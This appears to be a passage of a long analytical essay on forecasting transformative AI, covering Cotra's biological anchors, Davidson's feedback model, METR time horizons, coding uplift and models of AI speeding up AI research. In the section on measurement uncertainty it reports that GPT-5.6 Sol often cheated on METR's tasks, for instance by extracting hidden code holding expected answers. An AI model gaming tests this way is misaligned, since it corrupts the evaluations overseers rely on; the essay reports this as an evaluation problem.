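A hundredfold error in the compute forecast changes the total probability by 19 percentage points, and nearly all of that change comes from the middle requirement. The total can't exceed 90 percent in any year, however fast computing power grows.

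Cotra's full model gave about a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, as Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. Epoch AI's guide gives 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. A straight line between the figures for 2036 and 2050 gives roughly 24 percent by 2040. Strictly, these are probabilities that training will be affordable by each date. Cotra thought they were too high for early dates, because regulation or other obstacles might intervene, and too low for later dates, because researchers would have decades to find cheaper methods.

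### Cotra's revision and Davidson's feedback loop

Two years later, Cotra's personal estimates were 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050. She calculated that raising her 2036 estimate from 15 to 35 percent implied a likelihood ratio of about 3.

The main reason was that she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model able to do nearly everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because the sped-up field could then produce the rest. Programming also seemed learnable from short tasks, so she put more weight on the anchors that required less computation. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. The revision came mostly from thinking longer about the question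 rather than from new developments, so a forecaster shouldn't treat it as an independent sign that AGI had come closer.

Her new curve flattened sharply after 2040, adding only ten percentage points in the following decade. Readers objected that anyone who reached 2040 without transformative AI should expect more than a 20 percent chance of it in the next ten years. Cotra replied that spending was rising unusually fast from a low level and couldn't do so for long. If the boom ended without success, each later year would add less computing power and so less probability. One reader agreed that growth would slow eventually, but said that nobody could be sure this would happen around 2040 and that allowing for the uncertainty would smooth the curve.

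Neither of her forecasts fully accounted for AI helping to build better AI. Davidson (2023) added this in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He kept the idea of a compute requirement for AGI and added an earlier milestone, AI that can readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022. His best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the earlier milestone. Between the two milestones, AI can do a growing share of tasks, including research on chips and algorithms. That research raises effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks.

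If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, the 10,000-fold gap would take a little over seven years to cross. The feedback shortens that time and also brings AGI forward, because growth speeds up before AGI arrives. The median moved from 2053 to 2043. This kind of feedback is central to later forecasts such as the AI Futures Model.

### Why the dates were too late

By early 2026 there was enough data to check the inputs. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared Davidson's inputs with figures from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but measured growth was 10.7-fold. Their estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but they had left out the trend towards longer training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to grow about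 1.3-fold a year, compared with a measured 3.0-fold.

Alexander doesn't say how many years each error shifted the forecast, but we can estimate this roughly. He puts the gap between GPT-3 and the plausible requirements at about twelve orders of magnitude. The table shows how long it would take to close that gap at a constant rate, starting in 2020.

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date reached |
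|---|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6× | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Correcting everything except algorithms | 4.6× | 18.0 | 2038 |
| Correcting only algorithms | 8.3× | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Correcting everything | 10.7× | 11.7 | 2032 |

Correcting the input for algorithms alone makes the date more than eight years earlier, while correcting all the other inputs makes it less than four years earlier. The date in the first row is earlier than Cotra's median because she assumed that growth rates would fall after 2025 and gave weight to requirements much higher than 10^35. When Crox ran Davidson's model with the corrected inputs, it gave a date of 2030 for AGI.

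Cotra based her estimate for algorithms mainly on one paper by Hernandez and Brown (2020), who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The requirement fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because it is easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined test that many researchers are working on directly. Later research found that the rate can differ tenfold between tasks, and that it is slow on easy ones like matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Halving every 16 months is about a 1.7-fold improvement a year, so her estimate would have been well short of 3.0 even without her adjustment.

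Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist complained at the time that she had focused on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research criticized her for using single values instead of ranges for the price and algorithm trends. With ranges, the model would have given more probability to very early dates. Without them, it gave less than 10 percent to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

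A commenter on Alexander's article suggested instead that social pressure may have led to a respectable-sounding date, and that in that case Cotra would have adjusted something else if the algorithm figure had been higher. Alexander answered that Cotra had little freedom over that figure, since it came from the only usable study. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2022 post found several other ways to shorten the forecast. Kokotajlo also remembers changing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. None of this is evidence of bad faith, but the forecast depends heavily on who chooses the inputs, since honest choices can produce either 2030 or 2050.

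Alexander still thinks the model did well in most respects. It correctly predicted the spending on data centres and the continued success of scaling up existing methods, and it helped popularise the idea of measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can handle.

### How much of the progress comes from algorithms

More recent evidence suggests that algorithms matter even more than Alexander's account allows. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that is right and computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, as in Crox's figures, effective compute grows nearly 22-fold a year, and the twelve orders of magnitude would take nine years.

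Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Cotra's 2020 inputs imply about 7 × 10^26 operations for the largest run of 2026. So for these models, she overestimated the computation used, but underestimated algorithmic progress by more than enough to offset that error.

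This is hard to reconcile with Alexander's statement that improvement since 2020 "really has come from compute". It also weakens the main attraction of the method, which is that computing power is easy to measure and has grown steadily. Algorithmic efficiency has no natural unit. Researchers infer it from how much computation a newer method needs to match an older result, and the estimate depends on which result they pick. If most of the growth in effective compute comes from algorithmic efficiency, a forecast based on effective compute is largely a forecast of how quickly researchers will think of better methods.

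But computing power may matter more than its direct share suggests. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A shortage of chips could therefore slow both kinds of growth, so a forecaster who treats them as independent will be too confident that one will make up for a slowdown in the other.

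### Whether the brain says anything about the requirement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, rejected the comparison with biology. He argued that machines and living things solve the same problems in such different ways that the resources one uses are a poor guide to what the other needs. A better method could make AGI possible with far less computation than any of the main anchors, and he expected such shifts to matter more than gradual improvement. Alexander noted in *Biological Anchors* (2022), his summary of the dispute, that this objection makes Cotra's dates too late as well as less certain, because unexpected shortcuts can only bring AGI forward.

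Cotra had anticipated part of this objection. She argued that her median could be useful even if AGI came by another route, because other routes would probably be open by the time brute-force training became affordable. Karnofsky argued similarly on his blog Cold Takes that, over a century, the world would go from having too little computing power to run a model the size of the brain to having more than even cautious estimates require, and that researchers would have decades to solve any remaining problems. Read this way, the model gives a rough latest date for AGI, which Yudkowsky's objection mostly doesn't affect.

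Even the latest date may be too early. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, an online discussion, points out that animals evolved in an environment, and that simulating a rich enough one might take a lot of computing power on top of what the brains require. One participant thought shortcuts could cut that extra computation about a millionfold, so it isn't clear how much it adds.

Alexander later defended the anchors by arguing that the extreme ones cancel out, so the model's estimates barely change if you keep only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network learning from tasks of hours to days. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that averaging helps only when the guesses are sensible. If you multiply five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.6. If one guess is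 irrelevant to the question, averaging will not fix it. The essay takes the evolution anchor, in which worms account for most of the estimated computation, as a sign that the whole procedure had become detached from reality.

The essay also argues that a shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted has already happened. AI models now improve their answers by computing for longer when they respond, and GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 with at most about ten times the training compute, whereas earlier generations had needed about a hundred times. Alexander thinks this change is too small to count as a new paradigm. A commenter on the essay partly agreed with him, because running a model for longer on each answer soon costs more than hiring a person.

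David Schneider-Joseph made a smaller criticism that may be the most damaging, in a comment that Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra assumed that the algorithms of 2020 were a few hundred times less efficient than the brain, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would give almost the same answer in 2000 or 2040, although algorithms improve enormously over that time. It is therefore unclear which year's algorithms the requirement refers to. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, an error of five years changes the requirement by a factor of 243.

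### What the method gives for 2040 now

Suppose the largest training runs of 2026 use about 10^26 operations and algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020. Effective compute is then about 10^29 operations in 2020 terms. That is above the lifetime anchor's median, and transformative AI has not arrived, so we can drop that anchor and scale up the other weights so they sum to 100 percent. Cotra's remaining weights give the following rough probabilities.

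| Growth in effective compute from 2027 to 2039 | Level at the end of 2039 | Chance that transformative AI is affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6× a year | 10^36 | about 60% |
| 10.7× a year through 2030, then 3.6× | 10^38 | about 75% |
| 8.4× a year throughout | 10^41 | about 84% |

The middle row fits the evidence most naturally. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* found that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations will probably be feasible by the end of the decade, but computing power is unlikely to keep growing that fast for much longer. With these weights, the probability would get close to 85 percent only if effective compute kept growing more than eightfold a year for thirteen years.

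Using Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate for the years since 2020 raises today's level to about 5 × 10^30 and slightly raises each of the percentages. But the weights now matter more than the growth rate. Alexander's point that the extreme anchors cancel out holds for the median date but not for a forecast of 85 percent. The long-horizon and evolution anchors make up nearly a third of the remaining weight and account for most of the probability of late arrival. A forecaster who dropped them and kept the 10 percent reserve would get about 85 percent even with the slowest growth in the table.

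She would need a reason to drop them, and the model doesn't contain one. In his own forecasts, Kokotajlo kept Cotra's method of projecting computing power but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates of how much transformative AI would require. The best evidence about how much more computing power AI needs probably comes from what existing systems can do, and Cotra says her model hardly used that evidence.

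## Extending measured trends in AI ability

Another way to forecast AI is to measure what existing systems can do and extend the trend. The forecaster chooses a measure of ability, estimates how long it takes to double, decides what level would count as arrival, and counts the doublings still to come:

time left = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

If the measure stands at 10, doubles every six months and has to reach 80, arrival is three doublings away, or 18 months. Errors in the threshold and the doubling time have very different effects. If the true threshold is 160, arrival takes one more doubling, which adds six months. If the true doubling time is a year, the wait doubles to 36 months, and the error is larger for longer forecasts.

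### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates the time horizon. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses estimates for the rest. An AI then attempts each task six times.

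AI succeeds less often on longer tasks. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to this decline, which we can write as

P(success on a task of length t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50 percent time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives 0.8, or h/4^(1/b). If b is 1, an AI with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours has an 80 percent horizon of 10 hours. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) points out that an AI can get better at very long tasks and end up with a lower 80 percent horizon, because the curve has too few parameters to fit short and long tasks separately.

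A 40-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The people METR times know nothing about the project beforehand, so their times are closer to those of a new hire, and a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI can do a week of an experienced employee's job.

The first four rows of the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the collection to 228 tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the one for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from an evaluation by METR (2026).

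| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

By spring 2026 the best models succeeded at nearly every task in the collection, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it added much longer tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every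 3.6 months.

The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. In January METR calculated 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Going from a working week to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, which AI would complete around the end of 2029 at the slowest of these rates and in the spring of 2028 at the fastest. The choice of starting date matters a lot for forecasting whether AI will automate programming by 2028, but hardly at all for forecasts about 2040.

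### How uncertain the measurements are

METR got the 11.3-hour horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol by counting every attempt to cheat as a failure. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. If METR leaves those attempts out, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon is over 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current rate.

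The times humans need for the tasks are uncertain too, because METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend with this uncertainty included. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. An error that affects every model equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check. METR (2026) also tested some of its modelling choices and found that capping task length at eight hours lowers the 50 percent horizons by only 10 to 15 percent.

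A more basic problem is that doublings may not be equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AIs and found that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was above it. So part of the rapid growth between 2023 and early 2025 may be a poor guide to how quickly AI can improve on longer tasks, though growth has not slowed since then.

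### From coding uplift to a date

A forecast based on time horizons also needs a threshold, which is hard to choose. Lifland and colleagues say they don't know what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026 they therefore switched to a measure they prefer, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work.

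Their simplest model has three inputs, for which Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20x. The quantity that doubles is uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference. It has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, an Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

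The evidence for the 2x figure is mixed. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 4x on average. An experiment by METR found only 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. He also considered Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research as a whole, which should be lower than the figure for coding alone.

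The doubling time comes mainly from the Anthropic surveys, in which average uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the later survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised his estimate to 5 months because Lifland and Greenblatt think growth is slower.

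Employees of an AI company probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always overestimate uplift minus one by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct. If that factor doubled between the surveys, one of the 3.6 doublings wasn't real, and the doubling time is 2.7 months instead of 2.

The full AI Futures Model gives a median threshold of 32x. The group lowered this to 20x because the full model doesn't account for AI doing coding tasks less efficiently than people. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

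| Input changed | Doublings needed | Arrival of an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | 8.9 | spring 2030 |
| Threshold is 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 12 months | 4.2 | November 2030 |

All of these dates are well before 2040. August 2026 is about 160 months before the end of 2039, so 4.25 doublings would take longer than that only if the doubling time averaged more than about 38 months, nearly eight times Kokotajlo's estimate. Even if uplift today is only 1.04x, the doubling time would have to average more than 18 months.

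If a forecaster accepts this trend and still gives 85 percent, most of her remaining 15 percent must reflect the chance that the trend breaks or that 20x is the wrong threshold. A somewhat higher threshold would make little difference, because at five months per doubling it would have to be about four billion times to move the date past 2040. For the threshold to be wrong enough to matter, uplift would have to be the wrong thing to measure, for instance if engineers became 20 times faster and the company still couldn't do without them.

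The trend might also break if AI can't help with some of the work. Suppose AI does part of an engineer's work instantly and is no help with the rest. Doing half the work gives an uplift of 2x, but 20x requires doing 95 percent of it. If AI can't help with a tenth of the work, such as deciding what to build, uplift stops at 10x however fast the AI gets. Early growth in uplift doesn't show how much of the work AI can't help with.

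The group's complete forecasts reflect such doubts to very different degrees. Kokotajlo gave a 90 percent chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, while Halstead gave the same chance by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. Halstead and Lifland therefore both gave more than a 10 percent chance that it would not arrive before 2040. These forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, so the late dates don't reflect expectations of regulation or a deliberate pause.

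### Revenue as a third measure

The group's third measure is the revenue of AI companies. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had passed $10 billion. Its coding product, Claude Code, reached $2.5 billion nine months after release. Revenue reflects real work, since customers wouldn't keep paying for a system that did well only on tests. But it also depends on prices and competition, and tenfold growth can't last long, because three more years of it would take $10 billion to $10 trillion, about a third of the US economy.

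The group got similar dates for an Automated Coder from all three measures, which they find somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate forecasts would be. The full model uses each measure only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then converts that estimate into a date using the same projection of effective compute. If growth in computing power or algorithms slows, all three dates will be wrong.

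An Automated Coder is not transformative AI, since the milestone covers only programming at one company. To give transformative AI an 85 percent chance of arriving before 2040, a forecaster who is 95 percent sure of an Automated Coder by then must also be almost 90 percent sure that transformative AI would follow in time, since 0.95 × 0.895 is about 0.85. The coding trend is not evidence for that 90 percent.

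### How quickly forecast errors grow

Many technologies have improved exponentially for decades, so we can check how well extending the trend would have predicted their progress. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They assumed that the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year isn't automatically offset by a later good one.

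Let K be the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of past yearly changes the forecaster has observed, and τ the number of years she is forecasting ahead. The average squared error is then

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks. The τ²/m comes from not knowing the true average rate, since an error in the estimated rate repeats every year. The fraction in front accounts for estimating K from the same data. This table gives the square root of the result, in multiples of K.

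| Yearly changes observed | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 13 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9.7 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

METR's record covers about seven years. For a forecast 13 years ahead, the bracketed term is 13 + 169/7, or 13 from future shocks and about 24 from the uncertain rate, so most of the error comes from the short record. A forecast based only on the fast trend since 2024 has fewer than three yearly changes to use, and the formula gives no finite answer when m, the number of yearly changes, is 3 or less. Monthly measurements would improve the estimate of the size of the shocks, but they wouldn't help much with the average rate, because the precision of that estimate depends on how many years the record covers.

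To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each using only the previous six years of data. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because years of unusually fast or slow progress tend to come in runs. A formula adjusted for this fitted well. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than expected.

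They also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks, and that K is roughly three quarters of the yearly improvement. If the same is true of AI, we can estimate the chance that noise alone would keep the time horizon below a working year until 2040. At METR's slowest rate, one doubling every 196 days, the trend would produce 24 doublings by the end of 2039, and only 5.6 are needed. With seven years of data and shocks of about 1.4 doublings a year, the chance of falling that far short is about 4 percent, or 8 percent with the adjustment for good and bad runs. Falling short would mean an average doubling time of 28 months instead of six and a half, which most people would call a break in the trend.

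These percentages are probably too low. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. They judged each technology on its whole record, so one that improved for a while and then stalled was more likely to be left out. AI ability has also improved faster than any of the remaining 53 technologies, and it is much harder to measure than the price of a transistor.

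### Faster than exponential growth

The time horizon might also grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. One argument is that, past some length, longer tasks may not require new skills. Someone who can manage a project for six months can probably manage one for a year. An AI that had learned all the general skills could go from long tasks to extremely long ones almost at once.

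If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that is 10 percent shorter, the infinitely many remaining doublings take 3.6/0.1, or 36 months, in total, so the horizon would become infinite in late 2029. The shape of the curve matters much less for a nearer threshold. A horizon of one working year is 20 months away if growth is exponential, 16 if each doubling is 10 percent shorter, and 26 if each is 10 percent longer. This is part of the appeal of coding uplift, whose threshold is only about four doublings away.

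METR compared several curves in March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than one that becomes infinite at a finite date. Doubling times have been shorter since then, which could reflect faster-than-exponential growth or a single change of pace around 2024. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for faster growth by comparing AI with people, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. If AI's success rate falls no faster than theirs, there may be no task length at which people do better. The post suggests that this had more or less happened with Claude Opus 4.5, but acknowledges that the trend is noisy and that extending the ordinary time horizon probably makes more sense. This is not enough evidence for a forecast that relies on an infinite horizon before 2030.

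### Benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks have clear goals and answers that a program can check, which isn't true of most jobs. AI companies train their models by rewarding correct answers, and this works best when a computer can check them. AI may therefore be improving fastest at the kind of work that is easiest to measure.

METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

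Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmark performance and real work. He compared data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons inferred from the same models' scores on other tests. At an 80 percent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant, real work would be about a year and a half behind the benchmark at the current pace. That delay would matter little for a 2040 forecast.

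But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. If so, the doubling time is longer for real work than for benchmarks, and the delay increases every year. Four months of data from one company can't settle this. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. So performance on real work is also improving rapidly, though from a much lower level. The 2040 forecast depends largely on whether work that requires judgment will eventually follow the same kind of trend, and almost nobody has measured it for long enough to know.

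### Greenblatt's forecasts in 2025

Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 forecasts show how the same trend can move a forecast earlier or later. At the start of that year, he gave a 25 percent chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 and a 50 percent chance by the start of 2033. After GPT-5's release in August, he lowered these to 15 and 45 percent, as he explained in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

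Progress that year had been faster than before, with the time horizon doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. Greenblatt lowered his forecast anyway because he had thought there was a good chance of even faster progress, such as an eight-hour horizon by the summer. The same data made him more confident that rapid growth would continue for years, which raised his probability of arrival by 2033, but not enough to offset the absence of that faster progress.

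His forecast also depended on how long progress would take after AI reached 80 percent reliability on month-long benchmark tasks. He expected it to take about two years from then to automate research engineering, and another three to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research. A reader asked whether he was inferring too much from one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible.

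Then the trend sped up. Greenblatt had expected a doubling time of about 170 days and a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. That implies a one-week horizon in the summer of 2027, but AI reached it at least eight months earlier. Cotra also underestimated progress. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of more than 40. By early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, and by November the best models had reached about 40 hours.

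In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts the other way. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months. He also lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a simple exponential, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months. Opus 4.6 therefore affected his forecast twice, once as a point on the trend and once through the threshold. Both changes may be right, but a single model can greatly shift a forecast made this way.

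The latest surprise was METR's estimate in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The estimate is of the pace of AI progress, which is different from the 2x coding uplift. The speed-up is probably due mostly to AI's help with research. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

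Greenblatt's 2025 revision cut the odds of arrival by 2029 almost in half but reduced the odds for 2033 by less than a fifth. A year of unusually fast or slow progress should change a forecast for 2040 even less, unless it also changes the forecaster's view of whether the trend will last or what AI will be able to do when it reaches the threshold.

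## Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research

A forecaster who extends a trend in AI ability assumes that its causes will continue at about the same strength. That assumption fails if AI starts to do much of the research that produces better AI. Better models let researchers get more done, the extra research improves algorithms, and better algorithms produce still better models. If this loop is strong enough, a forecast based on past rates will give a date that is much too late. If it is weak, the growing difficulty of research will eventually cancel the speedup.

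### When progress accelerates and when it fades

A simple equation for the pace of algorithmic progress is

pace = k × L^a × C^(1 − a) ÷ A^b

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and the pace is the number of times it doubles in a year. L is research labour by people or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters compared with computing power. The exponent b sets how quickly good ideas get harder to find, and k is a constant.

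AI speeds up research by adding to labour, L. If AI does so much of the research that labour grows in proportion to A^s, and computing power stays fixed, the pace of progress is proportional to A^(a × s − b). Progress then accelerates if a × s is greater than b and slows if it is smaller.

Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so a is 1/2, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency also doubles research labour. Each doubling then multiplies the research input by √2, or 1.41. If every doubling takes 1.2 times as much research as the one before, the pace rises by 18 percent each time. If it takes 1.6 times as much, the pace falls by 12 percent. Starting from one doubling a year, ten doublings take 5.3 years in the first case and 18.5 in the second, compared with ten years at a constant pace. A modest disagreement about how fast ideas get harder to find can therefore lead one forecaster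 to expect an explosion and another to expect a slowdown.

The accelerating version gives infinitely many doublings within seven years, so some limit outside the equation would have to stop the acceleration. In the fading version, progress slows but never stops, because companies keep adding chips and staff. It slows only until these additions make up for the growing difficulty.

The equation also assumes that labour can always replace computing power, so that a hundred times the labour gives ten times the research. But a researcher with a hundred assistants and one computer would soon have more ideas than she could test. If labour and computing power are hard to substitute for each other, extra labour eventually stops helping, and the loop stalls unless AI also gets better at choosing which experiments to run.

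### From the AI 2027 model to the AI Futures Model

The *AI 2027* scenario came with a timeline model that extrapolated METR's time horizon. In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a critique of the model, objecting mainly to its faster-than-exponential curves, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. Such a curve becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, whether the time horizon starts at an hour or at a second. So the measured ability of current AI, which ought to be the main evidence, hardly affects the date. Titotal also argued that the curve had little theoretical support and fitted the historical data badly.

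Lifland released an updated model around the same time, but titotal thought it answered only some of the objections and left out most of them. The argument that longer tasks may stop requiring new skills gives some reason to expect each doubling to take less time than the last, but it doesn't establish how much less. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were describing disagreement over the shape of the time-horizon curve as a huge weakness of the method, because it could produce vastly different forecasts. This was one of their reasons for adding coding uplift as an alternative.

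AI Futures Project replaced its whole model in December 2025. The new one, called the AI Futures Model, predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

The AI Futures Model is a more detailed version of the loop. Effective compute determines how much of the coding AI can do. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each. The results improve algorithms, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over more of the work. Until an Automated Coder arrives, most of the speed-up comes from faster coding. After that, gains depend mainly on AI's research taste, which the model also ties to effective compute.

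Two of the inputs are especially hard to estimate. One is how much faster research would go if a company had unlimited coding labour but no additional chips. The group's 90 percent interval runs from 2 to 201 times faster. The other is how quickly AI's research taste improves. The group measures taste against the spread among human researchers and assumes it improves by about three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, which is roughly the gap between a median researcher and the best in 700. The time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence depends heavily on this rate, but there is very little data for estimating it.

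### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published the most direct evidence so far on how much AI speeds up AI research. Its staff had spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its AI for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

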